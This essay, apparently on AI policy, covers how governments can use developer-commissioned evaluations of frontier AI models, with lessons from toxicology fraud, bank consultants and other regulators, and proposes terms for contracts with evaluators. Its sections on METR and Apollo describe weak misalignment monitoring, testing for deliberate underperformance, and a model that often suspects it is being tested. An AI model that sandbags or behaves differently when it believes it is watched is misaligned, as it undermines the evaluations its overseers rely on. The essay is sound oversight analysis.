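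A government's own test is most useful when it differs from the commissioned one. Testers can buy access to the released product through an ordinary account, write their own tasks and use their own software to run the model. This gives them shallower access than the commissioned evaluator had, but a fault in the developer's material won't affect both tests. Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level requires several teams with no shared dependencies, for much the same reason.

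When two evaluators with the same material disagree, the disagreement can't be due to a difference in access, so it suggests that the evidence is ambiguous or that one of them made an error.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR's review of 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, contains an adverse finding and a favourable one that deserve different treatment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public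 version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR takes no fee from developers but uses free model credits. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR is far smaller than Anthropic, which can end the arrangement at any time. These are good reasons to discount a favourable judgement from METR, but they don't explain why it would exaggerate Anthropic's failings.

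**Access.** The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and called their work "relatively lightweight". They had less information than METR had in March, when Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. If the internal report left out a problem in July, the October reviewers had little chance of finding it.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that its comments led to only minor changes, which did not affect their conclusions. The review omits the withheld examples because Anthropic had left them out of its own public report. Anthropic sensibly wanted to keep descriptions of weaknesses in its monitoring out of search engines and AI training data, but readers must therefore rely on METR's account of what the examples show.

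**Competence.** METR knows Anthropic's monitoring unusually well. In March, METR reported that a staff member had found several new vulnerabilities by attacking parts of it for three weeks. However, the October review assessed an argument and did not test the models. The reviewers were not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered.

METR's adverse finding about Anthropic's monitoring is reliable enough to substitute for a government's own evaluation. METR had the expertise to judge the monitoring, saw the relevant examples, and had no one it would obviously want to please by reporting the finding, except donors who worry about AI. Officials do not need to repeat the work before they stop treating the monitoring as a strong safeguard. A government with the power to see the withheld examples should still ask for them, since they would show which weaknesses matter to its own decision.

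The agreement that risk was low can only corroborate other evidence, and it applies only to the models Anthropic had in July. A judgement that depends on limited capabilities becomes outdated as capabilities grow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR published its assessment of the newer Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, seven weeks before the review appeared. Decisions about later models should not draw on this part of the review.

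Two weeks later, with much deeper access, METR (2026) reviewed the same report's section on automated research. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This second review doesn't confirm the October one, because it concerns a different risk and comes from the same organisation. It does show why a government needs more from a report than a conclusion of "low risk". A government whose own rules depend on the early-warning threshold has reason to investigate whether the models crossed it, even though METR and Anthropic agree about the overall risk.

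### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Apollo Research, an evaluator that charges developers, got both a favourable and an adverse result when it tested GPT-5.5 in 2026. The model's near-perfect scores suggested that it wasn't underperforming on purpose, but in 52% of samples it showed signs of suspecting that it was in an alignment test.

OpenAI presumably paid for the work, since Apollo Research normally charges. Apollo's published rules bar work that would misrepresent its findings, but they don't give the share of its income that comes from OpenAI. The publication terms are also uncertain, because OpenAI hasn't said which version of its contract Apollo signed.

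Apollo could read the model's reasoning, which was the right kind of access for its question. An official would still need to confirm which version Apollo tested and for how long. Apollo also had a sound comparison in the samples where the model had no incentive to underperform. The test could not rule out that the model had suspicions it never wrote down.

The missing terms affect the two results differently. If OpenAI supplies 3% of Apollo's income and Apollo could publish whatever it liked, the high scores could corroborate a government's own test for deliberate underperformance. If OpenAI supplies 40% and had to approve every word, the scores are only a reason to investigate further. Without knowing the terms, a cautious official should assume something closer to the second case.

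The finding that the model suspected it was being tested is reliable in either case. OpenAI would presumably have preferred a model that didn't suspect a test, and Apollo had no obvious reason to invent the suspicion. Apollo does sell tests for scheming, so it may benefit a little from evidence that scheming is hard to measure. A government can accept the finding and plan its own tests accordingly.

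Even with ideal contract terms for Apollo, the high scores wouldn't be a substitute for a government test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave honestly for that reason. An official with time for only one request should ask OpenAI to let Apollo or a government evaluator repeat the test while suppressing the model's suspicion, rather than ask about the fee.

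## How other regulators use tests that the regulated firm pays for

Many regulators routinely act on tests that the regulated company paid for. American agencies let third parties check imported food, children's products, medical devices and mobile phones, and the companies generally hire and pay the testers, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). That report comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises other agencies on procedure. The Gujarat trial of pollution audits and the history of bond ratings suggest that such payments can distort findings. But regulators have kept company-funded testing for decades, usually adding safeguards after a scandal.

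### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

In the 1970s, American agencies approved drugs and pesticides based on animal studies that manufacturers commissioned from private laboratories. The largest laboratory was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago. Schneider's 1983 magazine investigation, *Faking It*, reported that IBT had run 22,000 toxicology studies in a quarter-century, by one estimate 35% to 40% of all toxicology tests in the country. Companies used more than 10,000 of IBT's studies to register products for the American market.

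One technician told a grand jury that mice and rats escaped from damaged cages, bred with wild rodents and came back at night to chew the toes of the caged animals. Another, Philip Smith, testified that a manager gave him a table for a pesticide study showing almost no early deaths among the mice, although the colleague who looked after them had told him that a huge number had died. Canadian officials later became suspicious and asked for the raw data. Smith said he then spent more than half of his time for four or five months inventing an animal numbering system that would pass their inspection. Raw data are a useful check only if the laboratory recorded them during the test.

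The fraud came to light in 1976, when an investigator from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited the laboratory and read its original records. They were full of an abbreviation that meant an animal's body had decomposed too badly to examine. The FDA then audited 867 of IBT's studies and rejected 618 of them, or 71%.

Replacing the bad studies took years, and many of the products stayed on sale in the meantime. In July 1983, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the makers of 34 pesticides 90 days to show that their products were safe or promise to do so, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983). That October, a federal court convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and of lying to the government, according to EPA (1983).

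There is some evidence that the fees were to blame. Company letters later disclosed in litigation show that in 1975 a Monsanto manager asked IBT to change a draft that called a Monsanto chemical "slightly tumorigenic", and IBT changed the wording to "does not appear to be carcinogenic". A Justice Department investigator told Schneider that IBT grew so large because companies knew they would get the results they wanted there.

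But IBT also deceived clients. It ended a study for the pesticide maker Chemagro after 14 months instead of 18, and did not tell the company for five years. The FDA was a client, and so was the Pentagon, which paid IBT more than $8 million for a long study of irradiated beef. A technician testified that staff hunting escaped rodents with chloroform accidentally killed dozens of the research mice and carried on with the test. If the government had paid for every study, it would still have received bad data, because nobody outside the laboratory was checking the work.

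### Inspecting the laboratories

The agencies responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The FDA's took effect in June 1979, according to *35 Years of GLP in Germany*. The EPA followed in 1983, and in 1989 it extended its rules to nearly all the research behind pesticide registrations. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory, but the laboratory must write a study plan, use trained staff, maintain its equipment and keep its records. Government inspectors can visit and compare a finished study with the raw data.

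GAO's *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the EPA inspected between 51 and 80 of about 1,400 eligible laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013. At the average of 69 a year, it would have needed about 20 years to inspect each one once. If it had picked laboratories at random, one that falsified data for three and a half years would have had about a 16% chance of being inspected in that time. The EPA tried to pick the laboratories that most needed inspection, but some of the data it used were wrong or missing. Over the same period, it cut its number of inspectors from eight to four.

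Most of the inspections also came too late to affect the first decision on a pesticide. EPA officials told GAO that in five years they had not refused or revoked any registration because of an inspection, although they had made companies repeat studies. These figures are more than a decade old, and the programme may have changed since.

Pesticide makers and trade associations were among those who complained about too few inspections. They told GAO that laboratories could lose business if they couldn't prove to clients or foreign governments that they followed the rules. Good AI evaluators may also want to be inspected, since it would help distinguish them from careless competitors.

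In May 2023, an EPA reviewer became suspicious of two studies from Palamur Biosciences, a laboratory in India. The EPA raised the matter through an international agreement under which countries inspect their own laboratories and accept each other's data. Indian inspectors visited the laboratory that July and confirmed that Palamur had falsified data in most of 58 studies dating back to January 2020. EPA (2024) announced the findings the following May. By then, four companies held registrations that relied on Palamur's data.

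This case went far better than the Industrial Bio-Test (IBT) affair, which ran for years and involved thousands of studies. However, the EPA generally accepts a study for review if the laboratory states that it followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and a laboratory that fabricates data will also falsely claim to have followed GLP. The fraud was discovered because a competent reviewer read the studies closely and could then have the laboratory inspected. An agency that had cut both its reviewers and its inspectors might have missed it.

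Critics also complain that regulators treat Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) as a mark of good science. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* objects that American and European regulators assessing bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, gave special weight to two industry-funded GLP studies and much less to many government-funded studies that did not follow GLP. A reply, *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, defends the regulators, pointing out that GLP lets agencies audit the raw data and reach their own conclusions, and that many laboratories have tried out the standard test methods and compared results. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) answered in *Good Laboratory Practices* that the rules were meant to set record-keeping standards and so make fraud less likely.

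The critics seem right on the narrow point that good records don't show whether a test was sensitive enough to find the harm. Records show that a laboratory did what it said it did, which is why the defenders had to bring up the separate work on validating the methods. An AI evaluator could likewise document every prompt and setting of a test that was far too easy.

### Bank consultants in New York

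The bank consultants investigated by New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) did real work and then softened the report because the client asked them to. This was less blatant than inventing data, as IBT's managers did, but it is closer to the main worry about AI evaluators.

After regulators found weaknesses in the money laundering controls at Standard Chartered's New York branch, the British bank hired Deloitte to review the branch and tell the regulators what had gone wrong. According to Orrick (2013), New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) later found that Deloitte had failed to act independently of the bank and had removed from its final report a recommendation aimed at rooting out money laundering. The recommendation dealt with how banks could manipulate payment messages to get around the controls. domain-b's *Deloitte agrees to one year New York ban* (2013) adds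 that DFS found no evidence that Deloitte had intentionally helped the bank launder money.

Deloitte paid $10 million and agreed that for a year it would not consult for institutions regulated by New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS). DFS also found that Deloitte had given Standard Chartered confidential information about other clients. AI developers worry about evaluators who work for several competitors at once, and this case suggests the worry is reasonable.

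PwC's settlement followed in August 2014. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ had hired the firm to search its past payments for dealings with countries under American sanctions. During the work, PwC learned that bank staff had written instructions to strip payment messages of details that would have set off an alert. PwC's draft report said that if it had known this at the start, it would have searched differently. The bank objected, and the final report said that the instructions had not affected the completeness of the data and that PwC's method was appropriate.

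PwC's draft report included a warning to regulators that the search might have missed something, but PwC told them the opposite in the final version. PwC said that its report had disclosed the relevant facts. An AI evaluator could similarly list what the developer withheld but drop the sentence explaining how that weakens the conclusion. PwC paid $25 million and agreed that its regulatory consulting arm would take no new work at DFS-regulated institutions for two years. The bank, which had paid New York $250 million in 2013, paid another $315 million in November 2014 for misleading the regulator.

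DFS could not have learned of the change in either case by reading the final report. It needed the drafts and correspondence, and the legal power to demand them. Accountancy Age's *Deloitte receives one-year ban on New York consulting work* quotes Deloitte's statement that the matter dated from 2004–2005, about eight years before the settlement.

Benjamin Lawsky, who ran DFS, blamed an "I'll scratch your back if you scratch mine" culture in consulting, as The Global Legal Post's *Deloitte accepts one-year New York ban* reported. The Deloitte settlement included a code of conduct that DFS intended to apply to other consultants too. Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year* gives its first rule, which is that the bank and the consultant must disclose to DFS the consultant's earlier work for the bank. The code also includes these terms:

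- The consultant may listen to the bank's views, but the conclusions must be its own.
- DFS sees the work plan before the work begins.
- DFS and the consultant may talk without the bank present, including about whether the bank is providing the access the consultant needs.
- The final report lists the bank staff who reviewed or commented on the findings.

Under this code, the bank still pays the consultant. The main change is that DFS can follow the work as it happens, so a consultant who drops a recommendation has to worry that DFS already knows about it. DFS can also use the list of people who commented to decide whom to question. This oversight takes up the regulator's time, and the right to call the consultant achieves little if the regulator never uses it.

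In 2015, a third consultancy, Promontory, paid $15 million and accepted a six-month pause in some new work after DFS criticised its reports on Standard Chartered. The PwC and Promontory reports suggest that Deloitte's conduct was not a one-off. Both predate the code, so they are not evidence that the code failed.

### Laboratories that toy makers own

American law lets some manufacturers of children's products test them in their own laboratories, which looks worse than paying an outside tester. After a series of recalls of toys with lead paint in 2007, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which requires manufacturers to have children's products tested at a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted. The Commission can accept a manufacturer's own laboratory if it finds that using that laboratory would protect consumers at least as well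 as using an independent one.

The Commission's rules treat a laboratory as the manufacturer's own if the manufacturer holds 10% or more of its shares. Such a "firewalled" laboratory must protect its results from undue influence by the manufacturer. It must notify the Commission immediately if the manufacturer tries to hide or influence a result, and its staff must be able to report such attempts to the Commission in confidence. When the laboratory applies, it must show how it trains staff to report pressure and provide signed records of who took the training. Manufacturers that use independent laboratories must train their own staff not to pressure the testers.

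The first beneficiaries included Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law. In 2009, the company paid a $2.3 million penalty over as many as two million toys with too much lead in the paint, and the Commission accepted several of its laboratories the same year. Consumer advocates were understandably unhappy. The argument for the decision is that a large toy maker may run a better laboratory than a small independent firm and has a lot to lose from another recall.

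The arrangement is easier to defend because outsiders can repeat the test. The legal limit for lead in paint is 90 parts per million. Anyone can buy a toy in a shop and have a chemist measure it, and two competent chemists will get about the same answer. If a manufacturer's laboratory reports false results, a competitor, a journalist or the Commission itself could expose it at any time.

The confidential reporting route is harder to assess, because a lack of reports could mean either that the laboratories are honest or that their staff fear for their jobs. It is still cheap to provide, and it reaches the people most likely to know about pressure. The excerpts OpenAI has published from its contracts with evaluators include no confidential route for reporting to a government.

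### Skilled-person reviews in Britain

British financial regulators have taken more control of reviews that the firm pays for. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority demand a report on a firm by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, consultancy or law firm. Under the older procedure, the firm hires the reviewer and the regulator must approve the choice. Since 2013, the regulators have also been able to appoint the reviewer themselves and recover the cost from the firm.

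Either way, the regulator decides what the report must cover. When the firm hires the reviewer, the FCA's rules also set some of the contract's terms. The firm must let the reviewer talk to the regulator, waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this, and require the reviewer to tell the regulator about serious problems that come up during the work. The regulator has the right to enforce these terms itself. OpenAI's Supplier contract is almost the reverse, because it requires the evaluator to get the company's approval before disclosing its work to anyone.

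The FCA typically orders a few dozen of these reviews a year. A review of a single control may cost tens of thousands of pounds, while one that covers years of customer files can cost millions. Regulators like the power partly because the bill goes to the firm that caused the concern, not to taxpayers.

The best-known review concerned the Royal Bank of Scotland's Global Restructuring Group, a unit that dealt with struggling business customers. The FCA chose Promontory to conduct it in 2014. Promontory examined 207 cases in detail and delivered a highly critical report in 2016, which is good evidence that a reviewer can be tough on the firm that pays it. The FCA published only summaries, partly because the law restricts what it may reveal about firms. The full report became public in February 2018, when a parliamentary committee released it after a leak.

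Promontory reached its settlement in New York during this review. Nothing suggests that Promontory softened the British report, but even a regulator that picks the reviewer itself has to choose from existing firms. Those firms are often large consultancies that also sell advice to banks, so a reviewer may be thinking about its next contract even when the regulator appointed it.

Firms also complain that they can't appeal to a tribunal against an order for a review and would have to persuade a court that the regulator acted unlawfully. They say, too, that reviews grow after they begin, at the firm's expense. A more serious worry for the public is that a regulator can lose the ability to judge a bank for itself if it keeps sending the hard questions to consultants. A government that always hired outsiders to test AI models would run the same risk, since its own staff would eventually be unable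 to tell whether a report was any good.

### When an agency should rely on third parties

ACUS considered the general question in its Recommendation 2012-7. It did not treat payment by the regulated company as a reason to reject an assessment. It told agencies to compare third-party assessment with doing the work themselves, and to consider:

- whether third parties can assess compliance effectively, given the standards and the technical subject;
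- whether the agency has the capacity to oversee them, and what that would cost;
- how much the agency would save on its own assessments;
- what the companies would pay, especially small ones;
- whether a working market in such assessments is likely to develop.

The second item is easy to forget, because agencies usually turn to third parties when they are short of staff. A programme that saves an agency ten inspectors may still need three people to oversee it, and an agency that can't spare those three is in roughly the same position as the FDA and the EPA before 1976. ACUS describes oversight as a duty. An agency might, for example, audit a set number of assessments each year or buy products off the shelf and test them. It should also state how it can punish third parties that break the rules, including by removing them from the programme.

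The rigour and independence an agency demands should depend on the risk. When a violation could do serious harm, ACUS calls for a high degree of both and suggests four kinds of rules to secure them. Accreditation rules set the competence a tester needs. Selection rules might require the company to change testers after a number of assessments. Performance rules cover what the tester must do. Reporting rules cover what the tester must tell the agency and the public, and can require it to send results directly to the agency. ACUS adds that some assessments may be inherently governmental, in which case government staff must carry them out.

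By this standard, a ministry could accept, with few conditions, a commissioned AI evaluation for a low-risk use. For severe harms, officials should insist on strict independence and on being able to check the work, but now they often have neither. However, the recommendation was written for agencies with legal standards to enforce, and it assumes that the agency can say what passing the test means.

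### How AI differs

New York could suspend Deloitte for a year because the banks could hire other consultancies. Few organisations can test whether an AI model might escape its developer's control, and suspending one of them for a year could leave some models without any outside test. A regulator would hesitate to suspend an evaluator, and the evaluator would know that. The shortage also makes some of ACUS's selection rules hard to apply, since a developer can't change evaluators every few years if only two or three are qualified.

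Chemists agree on how to measure lead, and toxicologists have compared their standard methods across many laboratories. Evaluators have no equivalent methods for measuring most dangerous AI abilities, let alone a model's intentions. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depend heavily on one decision about how to score cheating. An inspector could prove misconduct by finding that a laboratory testing toys had reported half the true amount of lead, but disagreeing with METR about how to score cheating would not prove misconduct.

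AI systems also change much faster than pesticides. A pesticide that IBT tested in 1972 was the same chemical in 1983, so a late replacement study was still useful. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) would also require a fresh review before a finding could be applied to a new version of the model or a different use. This rule is safer, but it would create a great deal of work for the field's few evaluators.

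Slow enforcement is much less useful for AI. Eight years passed between Deloitte's review and its settlement, more than twice as long as outside evaluators have been testing frontier models for their developers. If a government took eight years to discover that an evaluation had been softened, hardly anyone would still be using the model by the time the government punished someone.

Spot checks should be cheaper and faster for AI tests than for pesticide studies, so the lack of them in AI is harder to excuse. Repeating a two-year feeding study takes another two years and a new set of animals, but an evaluator can often repeat an AI test in days if the developer still provides the same version of the model. Software can also record everything a model writes during a test, whereas IBT's technicians could leave a dead rat out of the records.

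No public body regularly inspects AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator.

Some American states have started on the simpler job of deciding who counts as an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues describe SB 813, which California passed in September 2026. The law will have a state agency designate organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use these organisations. Another California measure, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to join a state register by 2029. Connecticut has set up a pilot programme with up to five approved organisations. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed by the Department of Commerce.

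A list of approved evaluators would help officials who now have to judge each one themselves. But an agency that approves an evaluator based on documents learns only what the evaluator chose to write down. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) would probably have qualified in 1975, since it was the largest laboratory of its kind and its clients included the FDA and the Pentagon.

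## Terms to require before the next evaluation

A government can set terms for the next evaluation if it acts before the developer and the evaluator sign a contract. Once an evaluation is finished, it can't change who chose the evaluator or what the developer withheld. An agency with legal powers can impose the terms. A ministry without such powers can make the terms a condition of buying the model, or announce that it will skip its own tests only when an evaluation meets them.

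### Choosing the evaluator

Drawing evaluators by lot would stop developers from looking for a lenient one. Suppose five honest evaluators would catch a dangerous model 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. A developer that knows this could hire the weakest, which would miss half of the dangerous models. An evaluator drawn by lot would miss 30% on average.

A draw helps much less if only two of the five evaluators can test for loss of control and one of those has a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues address this in their November 2026 paper on independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would assess AI systems against set criteria. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. A committee with fixed terms would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several bidders qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition.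 The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict or lacked qualifications, but could not pick the replacement.

This takes longer than having the developer contact an evaluator it knows. Developers would also lose discretion they value. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when that is. Developers have a fair interest in who sees their secrets. A right to object on security grounds, with reasons, would protect that interest without giving them a veto.

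### Paying the evaluator

A government could pay for evaluations itself, which would end the evaluator's financial tie to the developer but quickly use up a small agency's budget. Most proposals therefore have the industry pay and place an intermediary between the developer and the evaluator.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the founding companies to provide the first money. The fund could start without a new law, but companies that dislike the results could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, has the same weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years, and the trust holds the members' contracts, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

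Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy. They point out that American listed companies must pay for the body that oversees their auditors, and that drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. A separate administrator would collect the levy, assign the evaluators and pay them for completed work at rates that do not depend on their findings. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may benefit from a scheme that pays for more evaluations.

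Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading developers' releases at about two months. At that pace, six limited assessments a year would cost $3.6 million, using the upper estimate of $600,000 each. That is about 0.7% of revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. Deeper assessments would cost more, but the main obstacle to a levy is that a legislature has to pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. This approach would need fewer new institutions but put more power in one place.

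Insurers, rather than developers, could pay for evaluations. A company that insures a developer against lawsuits loses money if an evaluator misses a danger, so it has a reason to want an accurate test. However, the policy limit caps its losses. If the policy pays at most $500 million and a failure causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer bears 5% of the loss. Payment by insurers therefore seems better suited to ordinary commercial risks than to catastrophes.

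None of these arrangements removes an evaluator's need for the developer's permission to test.

### What AEF-1 requires

The contract must also define independence. The best-known starting point is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published in December 2025. Evaluators wrote this standard and now apply it to themselves. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* records that METR staff contributed to the standard.

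The table sets out its main clauses on conflicts of interest, with wording a government could add.

| AEF-1 | What it requires | What it leaves open | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2.2 | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by a rival developer | No control by any frontier developer |
| Section 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest | How far back to look | Ties from the past four years |
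| Section 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses shares that developers hold in it, including rivals' | Whether it may do the work anyway | A limit above which it may not |
| Section 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers | Disclosure of all three |
| Rule on personal shares | Staff stay off the evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the developer | Siblings who run or own part of the developer | A wider definition of family |

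*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies most of the gaps and compares AEF-1 unfavourably with the rules of medical and scientific journals. *PNAS*, for example, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. During METR's autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks, so a careful reader could allow for them, but an official who relied only on the checklist would not have known about them.

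AEF-1 can allow an evaluator to assess a competitor of one of its investors. For example, OpenAI chose Goodfire as an outside assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but does not bar it from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a small stake may not matter. A large stake could make an evaluator too harsh on its investor's competitor, though the usual worry is that evaluators will be too lenient.

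The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluation organisations that work inside them. This covers rivals as well as the company under review. The letter also rules out other significant business between the companies and the evaluators. A government that uses AEF-1 should add the letter's newer, stricter rule.

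*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), traces shared funders and staff among the Forum's members. For instance, one METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce. Such ties don't show that any finding is biased, and in a young field many people will have worked together. But an official who wants a second opinion on METR's work should look for an evaluator with different funders and board members, even if both evaluators meet AEF-1 in full.

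### Access and the promises of September 2026

AEF-1 can't stop an evaluator from worrying about whether it will be invited back. Giving evaluators a long-term place inside the company might help, and would let them see much more. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised outsiders employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

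In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues worked out what such promises could mean. In these assessments, evaluators have similar access to employees when it comes to a company's systems, staff and documents. The paper recommends starting with three subjects: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models pursue the intended aims. Evaluators would work at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. The company would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

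OpenAI's first pilots are smaller. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

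A pilot can reasonably start small, and OpenAI may widen it, but a government can't enforce a chief executive's promise unless a contract or law includes it. The Forum's letter gives a usable definition of employee-like access, which is whatever senior staff doing comparable risk assessments can see and use, except sensitive data about customers and other third parties. For an agency with legal powers, the draft EU rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) analysed in April listed more specific terms: the model's weights, the computers that host it, inspection of its internal state and every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

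Embedded evaluators are more likely than remote ones to see trade secrets by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, vetting and limits on what evaluators may take off site. Standard contracts would also save each company from negotiating from scratch.

More access also doesn't guarantee a useful answer, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove. A ministry could ask for a claim about its own planned use, for example that the model will not send files outside the ministry's network.

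Evaluators also need to protect their test prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind staff expect this to matter most in cybersecurity and government evaluations. Hiding the prompts also lets a government use sensitive information in a test. Because the developer is less able to watch for misuse, it will probably want to vet the people who run the test.

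### When the evidence is insufficient

Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, evaluators would record a plan before testing, including the evidence they need. If they later asked for more, they would record the request and their reason. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the evidence was still insufficient, evaluators could report that as a valid finding.

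Suppose an evaluator with full access catches 70% of dangerous models, but only 20% if the developer withholds the version without safeguards. If the evaluator can only pass or fail a model, withholding that version raises a dangerous model's chance of passing from 30% to 80%. If the evaluator can instead report that the evidence is insufficient, withholding that version no longer produces a pass.

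The rule works only if officials treat the result differently from a pass. If a ministry buys the model anyway and runs no test of its own, the developer loses nothing. Evaluators might also use the option to avoid a difficult judgement. Kalkar and colleagues want the finding to be well supported, so the evaluator should name the missing evidence and the question it would have helped answer. The report should also distinguish evidence the developer refused to provide from evidence that doesn't exist, because a developer shouldn't be penalized for the latter.

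An evaluator that reports insufficient evidence may fear losing its access next time. The Forum's letter asks for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A contract could add a fixed term, such as two years or the next four major releases, which the developer could end early only for listed reasons such as a security breach. Developers will object to being stuck with a careless evaluator, so incompetence can be one of the listed reasons, as long as someone other than the developer decides whether the evaluator was incompetent.

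### Reporting to the government

The evaluator should send its full report to the government on the same day as to the developer. If the developer then asks for changes, the government can compare the original with the revised version. New York's regulator could make that comparison only after it had obtained the bank consultants' drafts. The government would also see evidence that the public can't, such as the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's autumn assessment.

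Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the body that oversees evaluators, and giving the public a statement of the result and its limits. A regulator would get full access if the company needed to correct something. An agency that plans to cancel its own test needs the full report in every case, because it can't otherwise judge whether the favourable findings are sound.

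Early delivery means officials will sometimes read mistakes that the developer would have corrected. They should therefore treat the first version as a draft and wait for the developer's comments, unless the danger is urgent. The agency must also keep the report confidential, because the government would have trouble getting more reports if it leaked one.

The public version can leave out more. The Forum's letter would let companies redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluator should keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. "Intellectual property" could still cover almost anything inside an AI company. A contract should require a reason for each cut and set a deadline, after which the evaluator may publish.

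The evaluator also needs permission to describe its working conditions. Apollo Research got OpenAI's permission to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its pilot. This is a small concession for the developer, and other evaluators should ask for the same.

A pooled fund would make it easier to keep a public register of evaluations. The fund's administrator would already know which evaluator it had paid to test which model, so nobody would have to rely on developers to report unpublished evaluations.

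### Inspecting the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would accredit an organisation for particular kinds of work, so a body qualified to assess classroom tutors would not automatically be qualified to test hacking ability. They acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. The AI Office has begun to consider the question, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

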